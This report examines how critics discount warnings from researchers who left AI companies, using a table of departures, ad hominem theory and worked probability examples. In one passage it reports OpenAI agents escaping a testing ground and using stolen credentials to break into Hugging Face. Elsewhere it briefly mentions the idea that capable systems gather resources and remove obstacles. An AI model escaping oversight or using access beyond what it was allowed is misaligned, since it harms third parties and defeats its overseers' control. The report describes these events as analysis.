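# Motive attributions used to discount departing AI safety researchers

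## Who left the AI companies with warnings, and what motives were they said to have?

Since 2020, several researchers have left the leading AI companies and publicly criticised how those companies handle safety. Some objected to a particular decision, such as putting advertisements in a chatbot. Others warned that the technology could kill everyone. Critics have sometimes addressed the warnings themselves and sometimes attributed them to personal motives, describing the researchers as bitter ex-employees, losers of an office fight, members of a movement, or people with a new company to promote.

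On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and posted a warning on X. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted Coxon as writing that the people building AI earnestly believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". A week later, Ben Goertzel, a veteran researcher of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, replied in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). He called Coxon a "long-time AGI doomer" who had gone into big technology companies and then picked his moment to go public, with a network of allies behind him. Goertzel granted that Coxon was technically very good and that the fear seemed heartfelt. He separately attacked the ideas behind the fear that AI could kill everyone by 2030.

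Goertzel's remark about Coxon is a motive attribution, a claim that someone issued a warning because of an interest, feeling or allegiance rather than because of what they saw or reasoned. People usually make such claims to discount the warning, which means giving it less weight because something other than its truth could explain why the person issued it. The attribution may be true, false or irrelevant.

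A factual rebuttal works differently. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had forecast AI progress for OpenAI, told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Some OpenAI employees believed that this version contained GPT-4, then unreleased. A Microsoft spokesman replied, in the report as the NZ Herald reprinted it, that the tests had used no OpenAI model at all. Anyone with the records could check that answer, and nothing in it depends on why Kokotajlo spoke. (Later reporting on OpenAI's board favoured Kokotajlo: in December 2022 an employee took a board member aside to ask about a "breach" in India, where Microsoft had put out an early ChatGPT before finishing the safety review it owed.)

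Some doubts concerned a speaker's access or competence rather than motive. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found the case made by Kokotajlo and other former employees thin, and noted that Kokotajlo's only specific complaint rested on what "some employees believed". Suchir Balaji left OpenAI in August 2024 and accused the company of breaking copyright law. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, noted that Balaji was a computer scientist and not a lawyer.

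In practice, critics mix replies about facts with replies about motive. Goldman (2024) reported in *Exodus at OpenAI* that several well-known AI researchers, among them Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, thought the talk of extinction overblown. They said that AGI was still decades away, and that the people preoccupied with its dangers often drew their funding from organisations tied to one movement. The first is a factual claim and the second is a point about motive, and either could be right while the other is wrong.

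### Four kinds of attribution

A grievance attribution is the claim that the person is disgruntled, burnt out or settling a score. Meyer made a mild one about Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's team on readiness for AGI. Meyer said that new executives had taken over parts of Brundage's work, and that losing his economics group may have been the "final straw".

A factional attribution is the claim that the person belonged to a group that lost an internal fight. According to a Wall Street Journal account reprinted by To Vima, Dario Amodei and the other founders of Anthropic left OpenAI over safety, but also after jockeying over "power and credit". eWeek's *Inside the AI Breakup That Turned Into a $300 Billion Rivalry* also emphasizes a quarrel about who would have authority over Amodei. Some defenders of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, have dismissed both Amodei and Ilya Sutskever, the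 company's former chief scientist, as people who wanted Altman's job and failed to get it.

An ideological attribution is the claim that the person speaks for a movement that had already decided on its conclusion. Goertzel's reply to Coxon is an example, and it came with a coordination claim, that an organised group had planned or promoted the resignation.

A career attribution is the claim that the person gains a company, job, audience or funding from the warning. The later careers of several people who left give this claim some basis. Sutskever founded his own company, and Jan Leike, who had run a safety team with him, went to Anthropic, OpenAI's chief rival.

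People who warn of danger while still working at the companies face a different suspicion, that they are advertising a powerful product. Brundage gave this as one reason for leaving, writing that warnings of urgency "are often dismissed as hype when they come from industry". Coxon evidently expected the same response, since he wrote in his post, "This is not a marketing stunt."

### The departures

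| Date | Person | Role | Resigned or dismissed | Warning | Main motive attributed (blank where none is documented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | Timnit Gebru | AI ethics researcher, Google | Dismissed; Google called it a resignation | Ever larger language models bring bias and other harms | |
| Late 2020 to 2021 | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and about a dozen colleagues, who founded Anthropic | Research, safety and policy staff, OpenAI | Resigned | OpenAI was not careful enough about safety | Factional: a contest over power and credit |
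| February 2024 | William Saunders | Research engineer, OpenAI | Resigned | OpenAI releases products first and fixes them afterwards | |
| April 2024 | Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance researcher, OpenAI | Resigned | OpenAI will not behave responsibly as it nears AGI | |
| April 2024 | Leopold Aschenbrenner | Safety researcher, OpenAI | Dismissed over alleged leaks | Superintelligence is coming and controlling it is an unsolved problem | |
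| May 2024 | Ilya Sutskever | Co-founder and chief scientist, OpenAI | Resigned | Altman could not be trusted with AGI (made internally) | Factional: a failed rival for Altman's job |
| May 2024 | Jan Leike | Co-head of the superalignment team, OpenAI | Resigned | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | |
| October 2024 | Miles Brundage | Head of AGI readiness, OpenAI | Resigned | No leading lab is ready for AGI, nor is the world | Grievance: a shrinking job |
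| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma | Senior safety researcher, Anthropic | Resigned | "The world is in peril" | |
| February 2026 | Zoë Hitzig | Research scientist, OpenAI | Resigned | Advertising will push OpenAI to override its own rules | |
| 8 September 2026 | Jacob Coxon | Researcher on model training, Anthropic | Resigned | AI companies are "gambling with our lives" | Ideological: a "doomer" before he joined |
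| October 2026 | David Robinson | Led transparency work on the safety team, OpenAI | Resigned | OpenAI's level of care falls short of what is needed | |

The press tends to call all of these people safety researchers, but the label is loose. Coxon worked on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, describes a career spent on how to train models. Hitzig's complaint was about advertisements in ChatGPT. Here, a "departing researcher" is anyone who resigned or was dismissed from an AI company and publicly criticised its handling of safety, whatever team they were on.

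Sutskever fits that description least well. He and Leike ran OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on keeping a future superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) under control. They left within hours of each other. Leike at first announced only "I resigned" (Fortune, 2024), and his public criticism followed. Sutskever had made his case earlier and privately. As a board member, he voted in November 2023 to fire Altman, who was back within days. The memos Sutskever had compiled about Altman drew wide attention only with a New Yorker investigation, which Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) summarised.

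Few of the departures were dismissals. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI safety teams lost at least seven researchers in recent months*, drawing on reporting by Vox, names Aschenbrenner and his colleague Pavel Izmailov as the two OpenAI dismissed. Aschenbrenner published his warning after his dismissal, in June 2024, as a 165-page paper on the path from GPT-4 to superintelligence.

Some of the blanks in the last column are borderline cases. The New York Times noted that several of the former OpenAI employees who spoke out in June 2024 had ties to effective altruism, and that critics accuse that movement of promoting doomsday scenarios. The article did not say that these ties motivated the employees, though a reader may well infer it. Saying that people belong to a movement is a weaker claim than saying they spoke out because of it. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* describes Sharma's two-page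 resignation letter, which included footnotes and a plan to study poetry. Gizmodo mocked how little the letter said about what the peril was, which is a criticism of its content rather than his motives.

OpenAI's own statements to the press mostly did not discuss motives. The company responded to the 2024 group by saying it was proud of its safety record, and it wished Brundage well. After Robinson wrote that AI companies should learn from nuclear power plants, a spokesperson listed security measures, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). The attributions in the table came from journalists, commentators and people defending Altman.

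### Effective altruists, longtermists, doomers and accelerationists

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to try to do the most good. Its donors have paid for mosquito nets in poor countries, and part of the movement funds work on the risks of AI. The largest source of money is the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The foundation has given much of this money through Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. The movement also has a careers service, 80,000 Hours, which Goertzel says has for years told talented young people to take jobs at OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic and change things from within.

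Both the AI companies and their critics have ties to EA. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million when it was a nonprofit laboratory, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent donor whose cryptocurrency exchange turned out to be a fraud, badly damaged the movement's reputation, and hostile accounts of EA usually mention him.

Longtermism is the view, common within EA, that what happens to future generations matters enormously because there could be so many of them. If humanity's survival would mean a trillion future people, then lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point saves ten billion lives on average, more than the eight billion people alive today. On those numbers, preventing extinction does more good than almost anything else. Critics reply that such calculations let guesses about the far future override the needs of people now.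 Fear of AI does not depend on this argument, though, because someone who thinks AI might kill everyone by 2030 is worried about people who are already alive.

"Doomer" is a usually hostile label for someone who thinks AI may well kill or disempower humanity. The belief often rests on two ideas that the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized. One is that intelligence and goals are independent, so a very capable system could have almost any goal. The other is that nearly any goal, pursued hard enough, gives a system reason to gather resources and remove obstacles.

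There is no agreed probability of catastrophe above which a person counts as a "doomer". In 2024 Kokotajlo put the chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70 per cent. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and still worked there when he endorsed Coxon's post, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, which Nolan cites, the typical answer for extinction or something similarly severe was 5 per cent. Headline writers use "doomer" casually, as in Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026). In his essay, Goertzel uses "long-time" doomer to argue that the person had made up his mind before he had any experience inside a laboratory.

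At the opposite extreme, accelerationists believe AI should advance as fast as possible because its benefits are so large that delay is harmful. The best-known version, effective accelerationism or "e/acc", spread on social media from 2022, and its name is a play on effective altruism. Its followers tend to regard safety warnings as an obstacle to progress. Many people who reject the warnings are not accelerationists. Ng, Li and LeCun, for example, made the narrower objection that the danger was remote and that laws written to address it would stifle useful work.

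### Equity and vesting

AI companies pay their staff partly in equity, or shares in the company. Equity "vests", or becomes the employee's own, after they have stayed long enough, and anyone who leaves loses whatever has not vested. Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that Anthropic's employees must stay six months before any of their stock vests, and that he had left after four. He therefore took no Anthropic equity with him, though he still held equity in OpenAI.

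Until May 2024, OpenAI's standard exit papers required departing employees to promise never to disparage the company or risk losing their vested equity, which employees normally keep when they leave. Kokotajlo refused to sign and said he was prepared to forfeit his entire stake, which he valued at about $1.7 million, the vast majority of his net worth. After Vox reported on the papers, OpenAI said that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that it would drop the clause.

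## When does a speaker's motive bear on whether a warning is true?

Kokotajlo's willingness to give up $1.7 million is good evidence that he meant what he said about OpenAI. It is much weaker evidence that he was right, because people also make sacrifices for false beliefs. Similarly, a critic who correctly identifies why someone issued a warning has not yet shown that the warning is false or worth little. Whether the motive justifies either conclusion depends mostly on how much of the warning the listener has to take on trust.

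### The circumstantial ad hominem and the genetic fallacy

An ad hominem argument responds to a claim by criticizing the person who made it. In the circumstantial version, the critic alleges that the claim comes from self-interest rather than good evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Fallacies* gives the example of industrialists who paid for studies showing that their factories pollute within the legal limits. Those studies could be sound even though they serve the industrialists' interests, so a reader who dismisses them as self-serving may be rejecting a true finding.

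The genetic fallacy is broader. It means judging a claim by its origin, whether a person, a book or a movement, when that origin has no bearing on whether the claim is true. For example, it is fair to say that Bostrom popularized the main ideas behind the fear of AI and that a movement with rich donors took them up, but this history doesn't settle whether a very capable system would gather resources and remove obstacles. C. S. Lewis mocked a related habit in a 1941 essay and named it Bulverism, after its imaginary inventor, Ezekiel Bulver. A Bulverist assumes that the other person is wrong and explains how they came to believe it, without first showing that the belief is false.

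Philosophers label these charges differently. *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!* (Krabbe and Walton 1993) uses "circumstantial" for the charge that a person's words clash with their conduct or affiliations, and "bias" for the charge that the person has something to gain. This report follows the encyclopedia's usage, which is more common. In the paper's example, a politician argues in a panel debate that force may be necessary over Kuwait. A journalist objects that he is following the party line, that his view will win him votes, and that he has just bought a great deal of stock in an arms company. The politician could answer any of these objections, but the journalist then adds that a member of the politician's party can never assess the matter objectively. Krabbe and Walton call this "poisoning the well", because it leaves the politician nothing to say that his audience could accept.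 Coxon can answer Goertzel's remark that he was a "long-time AGI doomer", for instance by describing what he saw at Anthropic. Such a description would not help against a critic who held that nothing a "doomer" reports about an AI company can be trusted.

Some philosophers think the textbooks are too severe. Hitchcock, in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, argues that people who allege bias are seldom trying to prove their opponent wrong. He cites a Canadian climate scientist who told an audience that people with much to lose backed almost all criticism of climate predictions. When Hitchcock later suggested to him that such remarks usually serve as a warning to examine the opponent's argument very carefully, the scientist replied, "Exactly!" John Woods, in *Lightening up on the Ad Hominem*, also defends alleging bias, so long as the doubt it raises about the other side's good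 faith is provisional.

Hitchcock accepts that it would be a mistake to treat bias as proof that a position is false, and he disagrees with the textbooks mainly about how often people make that mistake. Goertzel's essay does reasonably well by this standard because he attacked the ideas as well as the man. A post consisting only of the word "doomer" is harder to classify because its author does not say what readers should conclude.

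Douglas Walton's *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme* (2010) proposes questions for distinguishing fair ad hominem arguments from unfair ones. Two of them bear directly on departing researchers. The first is whether the speaker's argument depends on their credibility at all. The second is whether the critic concludes only that the speaker's credibility is open to question, or that the claim is false.

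### Arguments and testimony

Credibility matters when a listener has only the speaker's word. Bondy (2016), in *Bias in Legitimate Ad Hominem Arguments*, describes a mother whose daughter Marla says her sister Carla has stolen her shoes. Carla says she was asleep. The mother has never caught Carla in a lie and has caught Marla in many, so she believes Carla. She is biased, but Bondy thinks she is entitled to be, because she cannot check the story and her bias rests on good evidence.

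Had Carla offered a proof in geometry, her record of honesty would hardly have mattered. Eliezer Yudkowsky explains why in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007). If something is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and experts who see those arguments come to believe it. An expert's belief is therefore a sign that good arguments exist somewhere. Once a listener has the whole argument and can follow it, the sign has done its work:

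P(true | argument and expert's belief) = P(true | argument)

Yudkowsky compares this to a sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night and wets the pavement. Knowing that it is night gives a walker some evidence about whether the pavement is slippery, but once the walker knows that the sprinkler is on, which is much stronger evidence, the hour makes no difference. Yudkowsky is also one of the best-known people to have warned that AI will probably kill everyone, and some readers may distrust him for that reason. They can apply the principle to his own argument, since whether the equation is correct doesn't depend on who wrote it.

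He states two limits. A real expert is more likely to know of counterevidence the listener has never seen, and some steps in an argument need a feel for the subject that takes decades to acquire. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman similarly separates the "exoteric" statements in an expert's case, which an outsider can check, from the "esoteric" ones, which an outsider cannot. An argument about AI usually contains both, so most readers still have to take parts of it on the speaker's word.

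The warnings in the table of departures vary a good deal in how much they depend on the speaker's word. Aschenbrenner's 165 pages on the path to superintelligence are mostly argument, and a reader can dispute his extrapolations without knowing why OpenAI dismissed him. Anyone who knows about nuclear power plants can assess Robinson's comparison between them and AI companies. Leike's complaint that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety summarized what he had seen inside the company, so outsiders had to rely largely on his word. Kokotajlo's claim about Bing in India was also testimony at first, but it became easier to check once other people described the same release.

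Coxon's post contains both kinds of statement. His claim that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade is a forecast, and people can argue about it without knowing anything about him. But he also says that the people building AI earnestly believe this, and his honesty matters there because he is reporting on his colleagues. Readers don't have to rely on him alone, since Hubinger endorsed the post while still at Anthropic.

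Audiences may still consider motive where they should ignore it. Yap argues in *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony* that biases can make a personal attack seem effective even to people who recognise that it is irrelevant.

### Sincerity, competence and independence

When a listener has to take a warning on trust, it matters whether the speaker is sincere, competent and independent. They are sincere if they believe what they are saying, and competent if they are able to judge it. They are independent if the warning depended on what they found at the company, and not on a view they brought with them or picked up from a friend. Each kind of motive attribution bears on these qualities differently.

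| Attribution | What the critic puts in doubt | What may survive even if the attribution is true |
|---|---|---|
| Grievance | Sincerity, if anger led the person to exaggerate; competence, if anger clouded their judgement | The events they describe, which may have caused the grievance |
| Factional | Independence, since the losing side would call the winners reckless anyway | Detailed knowledge of what the two sides disagreed about |
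| Ideological | Independence from earlier beliefs | Sincerity, and often technical competence |
| Coordination | Independence from other people giving the same warning | The accuracy of each person's own account |
| Career | Sincerity, if the person stands to gain by alarming people | Competence, and anything a listener can check |

Goertzel conceded that Coxon was skilled and sincere. His case for discounting Coxon therefore rests almost entirely on doubts about Coxon's independence, and further proof of Coxon's honesty would not rebut it.

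A critic can point to a speaker's interests without accusing the speaker of lying. Alvin Goldman gives the example of an expert witness whom defence lawyers hire repeatedly, and who may come to sincerely believe whatever keeps the work coming. Departing researchers who went on to found or join a rival could likewise have talked themselves into a low opinion of their old employer.

A grievance can come from the same problem the warning describes. Suppose a company denies its safety team the resources it needs, and the head of the team leaves in a fury. A critic who calls that person bitter is right, but the lack of resources caused the bitterness. Anger counts against the warning only to the extent that the person would have been as angry, and as public about it, at a company that had done nothing wrong.

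### A worked example with invented numbers

That last comparison is the likelihood ratio, which is how likely the warning is if the danger is real divided by how likely it is if the danger is not real. It gives a way to calculate how much to discount the warning. The numbers below are invented, and only the reasoning applies to real cases.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that an AI lab is careless about a serious danger, and then an employee resigns and says publicly that it is. If the employee had no strong views about AI beforehand ("uncommitted"), the chance of such a warning might be 20% when the lab is careless and 2% when it is careful, making the warning ten times as likely in the careless case. The probability that the lab is careless and the employee warns is then 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06, and the probability that the lab is careful and the employee warns is 0.70 × 0.02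 = 0.014. The first figure is about 81% of the total, so the listener should now be about 81% confident that the lab is careless.

Now suppose the employee was "committed", meaning they already believed AI was a grave danger, and would have a 60% chance of warning if the lab were careless and a 40% chance if it were careful. The warning is only 1.5 times as likely if the lab is careless, so hearing it raises the listener's belief that the lab is careless from 30% to about 39%.

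| Who gives the warning | Chance of warning if the lab is careless | Chance of warning if it is careful | Likelihood ratio | Belief that the lab is careless, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncommitted employee | 20% | 2% | 10 | 81% |
| Committed employee | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 39% |
| Either type, equally likely beforehand | 40% | 21% | 1.9 | 45% |

Often the listener does not know which type of person has spoken. If both types seemed equally likely beforehand, the warning has a 45% chance of being true. This is closer to the 39% for committed people than to the 81% for the other type, because committed people warn much more often. On these figures, they give about 86% of all warnings, so a warning is itself evidence that the speaker was committed all along. In this model, critics therefore have good reason to guess that an unknown resigner who gives a warning was probably a "doomer"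 already.

Belief does not fall below its starting 30% in any of the rows. Discounting a warning completely means giving it a likelihood ratio of 1, which leaves the listener's belief unchanged. Belief would fall only if the speaker were more likely to warn about a careful lab than a careless one, as a saboteur who targets only the best-run companies would be. It is therefore a mistake to reason that "only a doomer would say that, so the lab is probably fine" unless the listener already thought the lab was probably fine.

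Most of the disagreement over committed people concerns the 40% chance that they would have warned about a careful lab anyway. If that chance were 10%, the same warning from the same person would raise the listener's estimate to 72%. The starting estimate matters too, since a listener who began at 5% would reach only 34% after hearing the uncommitted employee and 7% after hearing the committed one. Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford analyse fallacies in these terms, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In their account, an argument has no fixed strength, and two people with different initial beliefs can reasonably rate the same one differently.

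### The same test for reassurance

Executives and staff who hold shares in an AI company have a reason to call it careful. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an executive with a large stake would call the lab careful 95% of the time if it is careful and 85% of the time if it is careless. A listener who thought there was a 30% chance that the lab was careless would lower that to about 28% after hearing the executive call it careful. The same statement from an outside inspector with nothing at stake, who would call a careful lab careful 80% of the time and a careless one careful 20% of the time, would lower it to about 10%.

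The executive's silence would be more informative than praise. If someone who almost always reassures the public fails to do so, the listener's belief should rise to about 56%.

Medicine provides some evidence of how much difference an interest can make. Alvin Goldman cites a 1999 study by Friedberg and colleagues of published reports on new cancer drugs. Unfavourable conclusions appeared in 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of that gap may come from companies choosing to test drugs they already expected to do well. Either way, a reader who knows that a drug company sponsored a report should give less weight to a favourable conclusion and more to an unfavourable one.

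The same reasoning applies to critics of the warnings. An investor in AI who calls a departing researcher an ideologue would probably have said something similar whether or not the researcher was right, so the remark alone is weak evidence against the warning. If the investor also argues that AGI is decades away, other people can evaluate that forecast without knowing what the investor owns. Goldman observes that a whole research community may habitually overstate its evidence to improve its chances of funding. Researchers who study AI risk are open to that suspicion, and so are companies raising money on the promise of AI. Some people have conflicting interests, such as Moskovitz, who has put money into both AI safety and Anthropic.

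But if people suspect everyone's motives without restraint, insiders cannot say anything credibly. Krabbe and Walton illustrate this with Wilma, who sits on the board of a coal company. When she says that people exaggerate the problem of acid rain, Bob points to her board seat. If she had called acid rain a serious problem, her critics could have asked why she was helping to cause it.

An AI researcher who reassures the public can be accused of protecting their shares, one who raises the alarm while still employed can be accused of advertising a powerful product, and one who leaves first can be dismissed as bitter or a "doomer". Krabbe and Walton conclude that a charge of bias should put a burden on the speaker that the speaker can meet. Wilma can admit her interest and cite an investigation by an independent agency. A departing researcher can produce a document, name an incident that others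 witnessed, or point to a colleague who agrees and has something to lose by saying so.

### When several people say the same thing

Several of the former OpenAI employees who spoke out in June 2024 had ties to effective altruism, and a listener could reasonably ask how many separate warnings they amounted to. Alvin Goldman works through this problem with likelihood ratios. Suppose X says that a lab is careless and then Y says so too. The ratio for the pair is the ratio for X multiplied by a further ratio for Y:

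P(Y agrees | X has warned, lab careless) ÷ P(Y agrees | X has warned, lab careful)

If Y is a disciple who repeats whatever X says, both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. The same is true if Y agrees with X 80% of the time regardless of whether X is right, because 80% divided by 80% is also 1. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

In the invented example, one committed employee's warning raised the listener's probability that the lab is careless from 30% to 39%. Warnings from ten committed employees who had each reached the same view separately would raise it to 96%. If the other nine were only echoing the first, it would stay at 39%. Real social circles fall in between. Suppose each of the nine, having heard the first, joins in with probability 50% if the lab is careless and 45% if it is careful, and none of them influences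 another. If all nine join in, the probability rises to about 62%. A critic can therefore weaken a group of warnings more by showing that the people all talk to each other than by showing that they are all worried by temperament.

A second person's agreement can still count when the two people know each other, however. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. The second person may have got their evidence separately, as a second eyewitness does, or may have heard the first person's reasons, looked for flaws in them and found none. Kokotajlo's account of the Bing release and the employee's approach to an OpenAI board member in December 2022 are closer to one report than two if Kokotajlo heard about the release from that employee, but they are two reports if he learned of it some other way.

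In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that Goldman's argument relies on a principle that is not true in general, that fully dependent opinions add nothing. The principle could fail because people choose whom to believe. If ten capable engineers who work in the same building all trust a colleague's account over the company's, their choice is some evidence that the colleague is reliable, even if none of them has checked the details.

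Agreement among critics or defenders of the companies can also lack independence. Ten employees who vouch for their company have the same employer and often own the same stock. If twenty commentators call a researcher a "doomer" after reading the same essay, their comments should count as a single attribution.

### Who joins and who leaves

The best argument for discounting these warnings is that the people who give them are selected for alarm at every stage, from applying for the job to speaking publicly. People who already fear AI are more likely to apply for safety jobs, so a lab's safety staff are not a random sample of those who have looked at the evidence. Once hired, those who find the lab reassuring tend to stay, the most alarmed tend to leave, and only some of those who leave speak publicly. Even a careful lab would therefore produce a few warnings. If a company had 1,000 worried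 employees, and each had a 1% chance of resigning with a public warning even though the company was doing everything right, the public would hear about ten warnings.

A listener should also take into account the people who say nothing. In the worked example, a committed employee who does not warn lowers the listener's belief from 30% to about 22%. But silence is informative only when people are free to speak. OpenAI's old exit papers discouraged criticism, so the quiet departures before May 2024 are poor evidence that all was well.

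Defenders of the researchers can reply that companies hire worried people on purpose, because the job is to look for dangers and someone who had never been troubled by them would be an odd choice. If earlier worry were enough to discredit someone, a company could discredit all its internal critics just by staffing its safety team with people who care about safety. It would also be awkward for the company to make this charge itself, since it judged the same people fit to assess its risks when it hired them.

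The worry and the warning are often about different things, too. A person can believe that AI is dangerous without believing that their employer is careless with it, and a frightened person who takes a job at an AI company may well think that this company is handling the danger better than most. Goertzel's account of 80,000 Hours weakens that reply in some cases, since people who join a company to change it from within may have thought badly of it from the start. But if Coxon was a "doomer" before he joined the industry, he was one throughout the three years he spent training models, so the belief alone cannot explain why he resigned in September 2026 and not earlier. Goertzel answers that Coxon picked his moment, but that claim needs evidence beyond the fact that Coxon was already afraid.

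## Were they disgruntled employees?

It is hard to find a public statement in which an AI company calls a departing researcher disgruntled. OpenAI responded to the departures of Leike and Sutskever with reassurances about safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). When companies have fired someone, they have usually alleged misconduct or a policy breach.

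The word "disgruntled" tends to come from outside the companies. Dean W. Ball, who writes about AI policy, used it in an argument with a reader of his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, after OpenAI broke up the superalignment team. Ball thought the decision was probably healthy, and wrote that "claims from disgruntled employees don't update my model of this situation much". The reader asked why the remaining staff, who had stock options to protect, deserved more trust than people who were damaging their own. Ball answered that he had never said anyone should ignore the leavers. He wrote that he would be swayed by a single example of a model behaving as people worried about extinction had predicted.

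There is now at least one possible example. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing ground and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a hub where developers share AI models (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). Ball might not accept the break-in as an example, but the evidence for it doesn't depend on testimony from anyone who left in 2024.

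Even writers who take the warnings seriously can treat a grievance as a reason to trust them less. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* stressed that Hubinger, who was still at Anthropic, had not made "a disgruntled exit". This implies that his estimate of the risk would have been worth less if he had.

### Google and Timnit Gebru

The pattern of citing conduct goes back at least to Gebru's departure from Google in December 2020. Gebru co-led the company's Ethical AI team and had written a paper with colleagues on the risks of large language models, which managers told her to retract.

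She then sent two emails. In one, which she did not publish, she told Google that she would not retract the paper without further discussion and would resign after a suitable period if there was none, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Google AI ethics co-lead says she was fired*. She sent the other to an internal mailing list for women and their allies, telling colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because nobody in charge was accountable for the results.

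Google accepted Gebru's resignation and cut off her access at once. Megan Kacholia, the manager who wrote to her, said her job should end sooner than Gebru had proposed because parts of the second email were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager", as quoted in Silicon UK's *Google Fires AI Researcher Timnit Gebru*. Business Insider's *One of Google's leading AI researchers says she's been fired in retaliation* records Gebru's public reply, "I hadn't resigned". She had threatened to leave later, but Google chose the date and gave her behaviour as the reason. "Dismissed" therefore seems the better description, though Google had some basis for calling it a resignation.

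Jeff Dean, then head of Google's research division, sent staff a longer account. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* printed it along with Gebru's email to the list. Dean wrote that the paper had reached reviewers a day before its deadline, when the rules required two weeks, and that it ignored newer work on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru wrote that she had alerted the public relations and policy staff before she started writing, and had then waited two months while they did little but ask for updates. Both could be right, because she could have told those staff about the paper early and still submitted the finished draft late.

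Dean came closest to attributing a grievance to Gebru when he wrote that he felt bad that she had "gotten to a place where she feels this way". Nearly everything else in his email was about procedure or the quality of the paper.

Gebru was certainly aggrieved. In her email, she described harassment and said that Google constantly dehumanised people like her. But she had written the paper before the dispute, and she and her co-authors published it in 2021. Her anger bears more on her account of how Google treated her than on the paper.

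### OpenAI's disputed dismissals

In April 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner for allegedly leaking information. Woo and Palazzolo, who broke the story, wrote that it was unclear what he had leaked. They also described him as an ally of Sutskever, who had tried to remove Altman a few months earlier.

Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* summarised a podcast interview that June in which Aschenbrenner gave his side. He said he had written a memo calling the company's protection against foreign theft "egregiously insufficient" and shared it with colleagues and some of the leadership. After a serious security incident, he also sent it to board members, and HR gave him a formal warning. Several months later, OpenAI fired him over a different document, about safety and security measures, that he had shared with outside researchers. He said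 he had removed the sensitive details. According to him, the company objected to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028, although OpenAI had already published a similar timetable. He also said an OpenAI lawyer had asked whether he and his team were loyal to the company.

Aschenbrenner and OpenAI contradict each other on whether the memo led to his firing. Aschenbrenner said OpenAI had told him the memo was the reason he was getting "a firing and not a warning". OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that "this did not lead to his separation", in a New York Times report reprinted by The Star as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). A written record of the dismissal meeting might settle the disagreement, but neither side has published one.

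The same article reports that early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about the design of its technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models, and executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no tie to a foreign government. The breach gives some support to Aschenbrenner's memo, although it fell short of the theft he feared. The case for better security doesn't depend on whether he was bitter about losing his job, or on the hedge fund he later built around his forecasts, which Fortune (2025) profiled.

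Ryan Beiermeister's case is harder to assess. OpenAI fired her as vice president for product policy in early January 2026. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI told her the dismissal related to sexual discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false". The Journal's anonymous sources said she had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT, and Tech Brew adds that she had raised concerns about safeguards against child exploitation. OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised.

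Beiermeister only loosely fits the definition of a departing researcher, since she objected inside the company and the press reported her objections afterwards. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), who want stronger legal protection for AI staff, say in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that "almost no one can prove her firing was retaliation". An outsider would find it just as hard to prove that the firing wasn't retaliation.

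A larger dispute began on 1 October 2026, when the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation into the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident independently.

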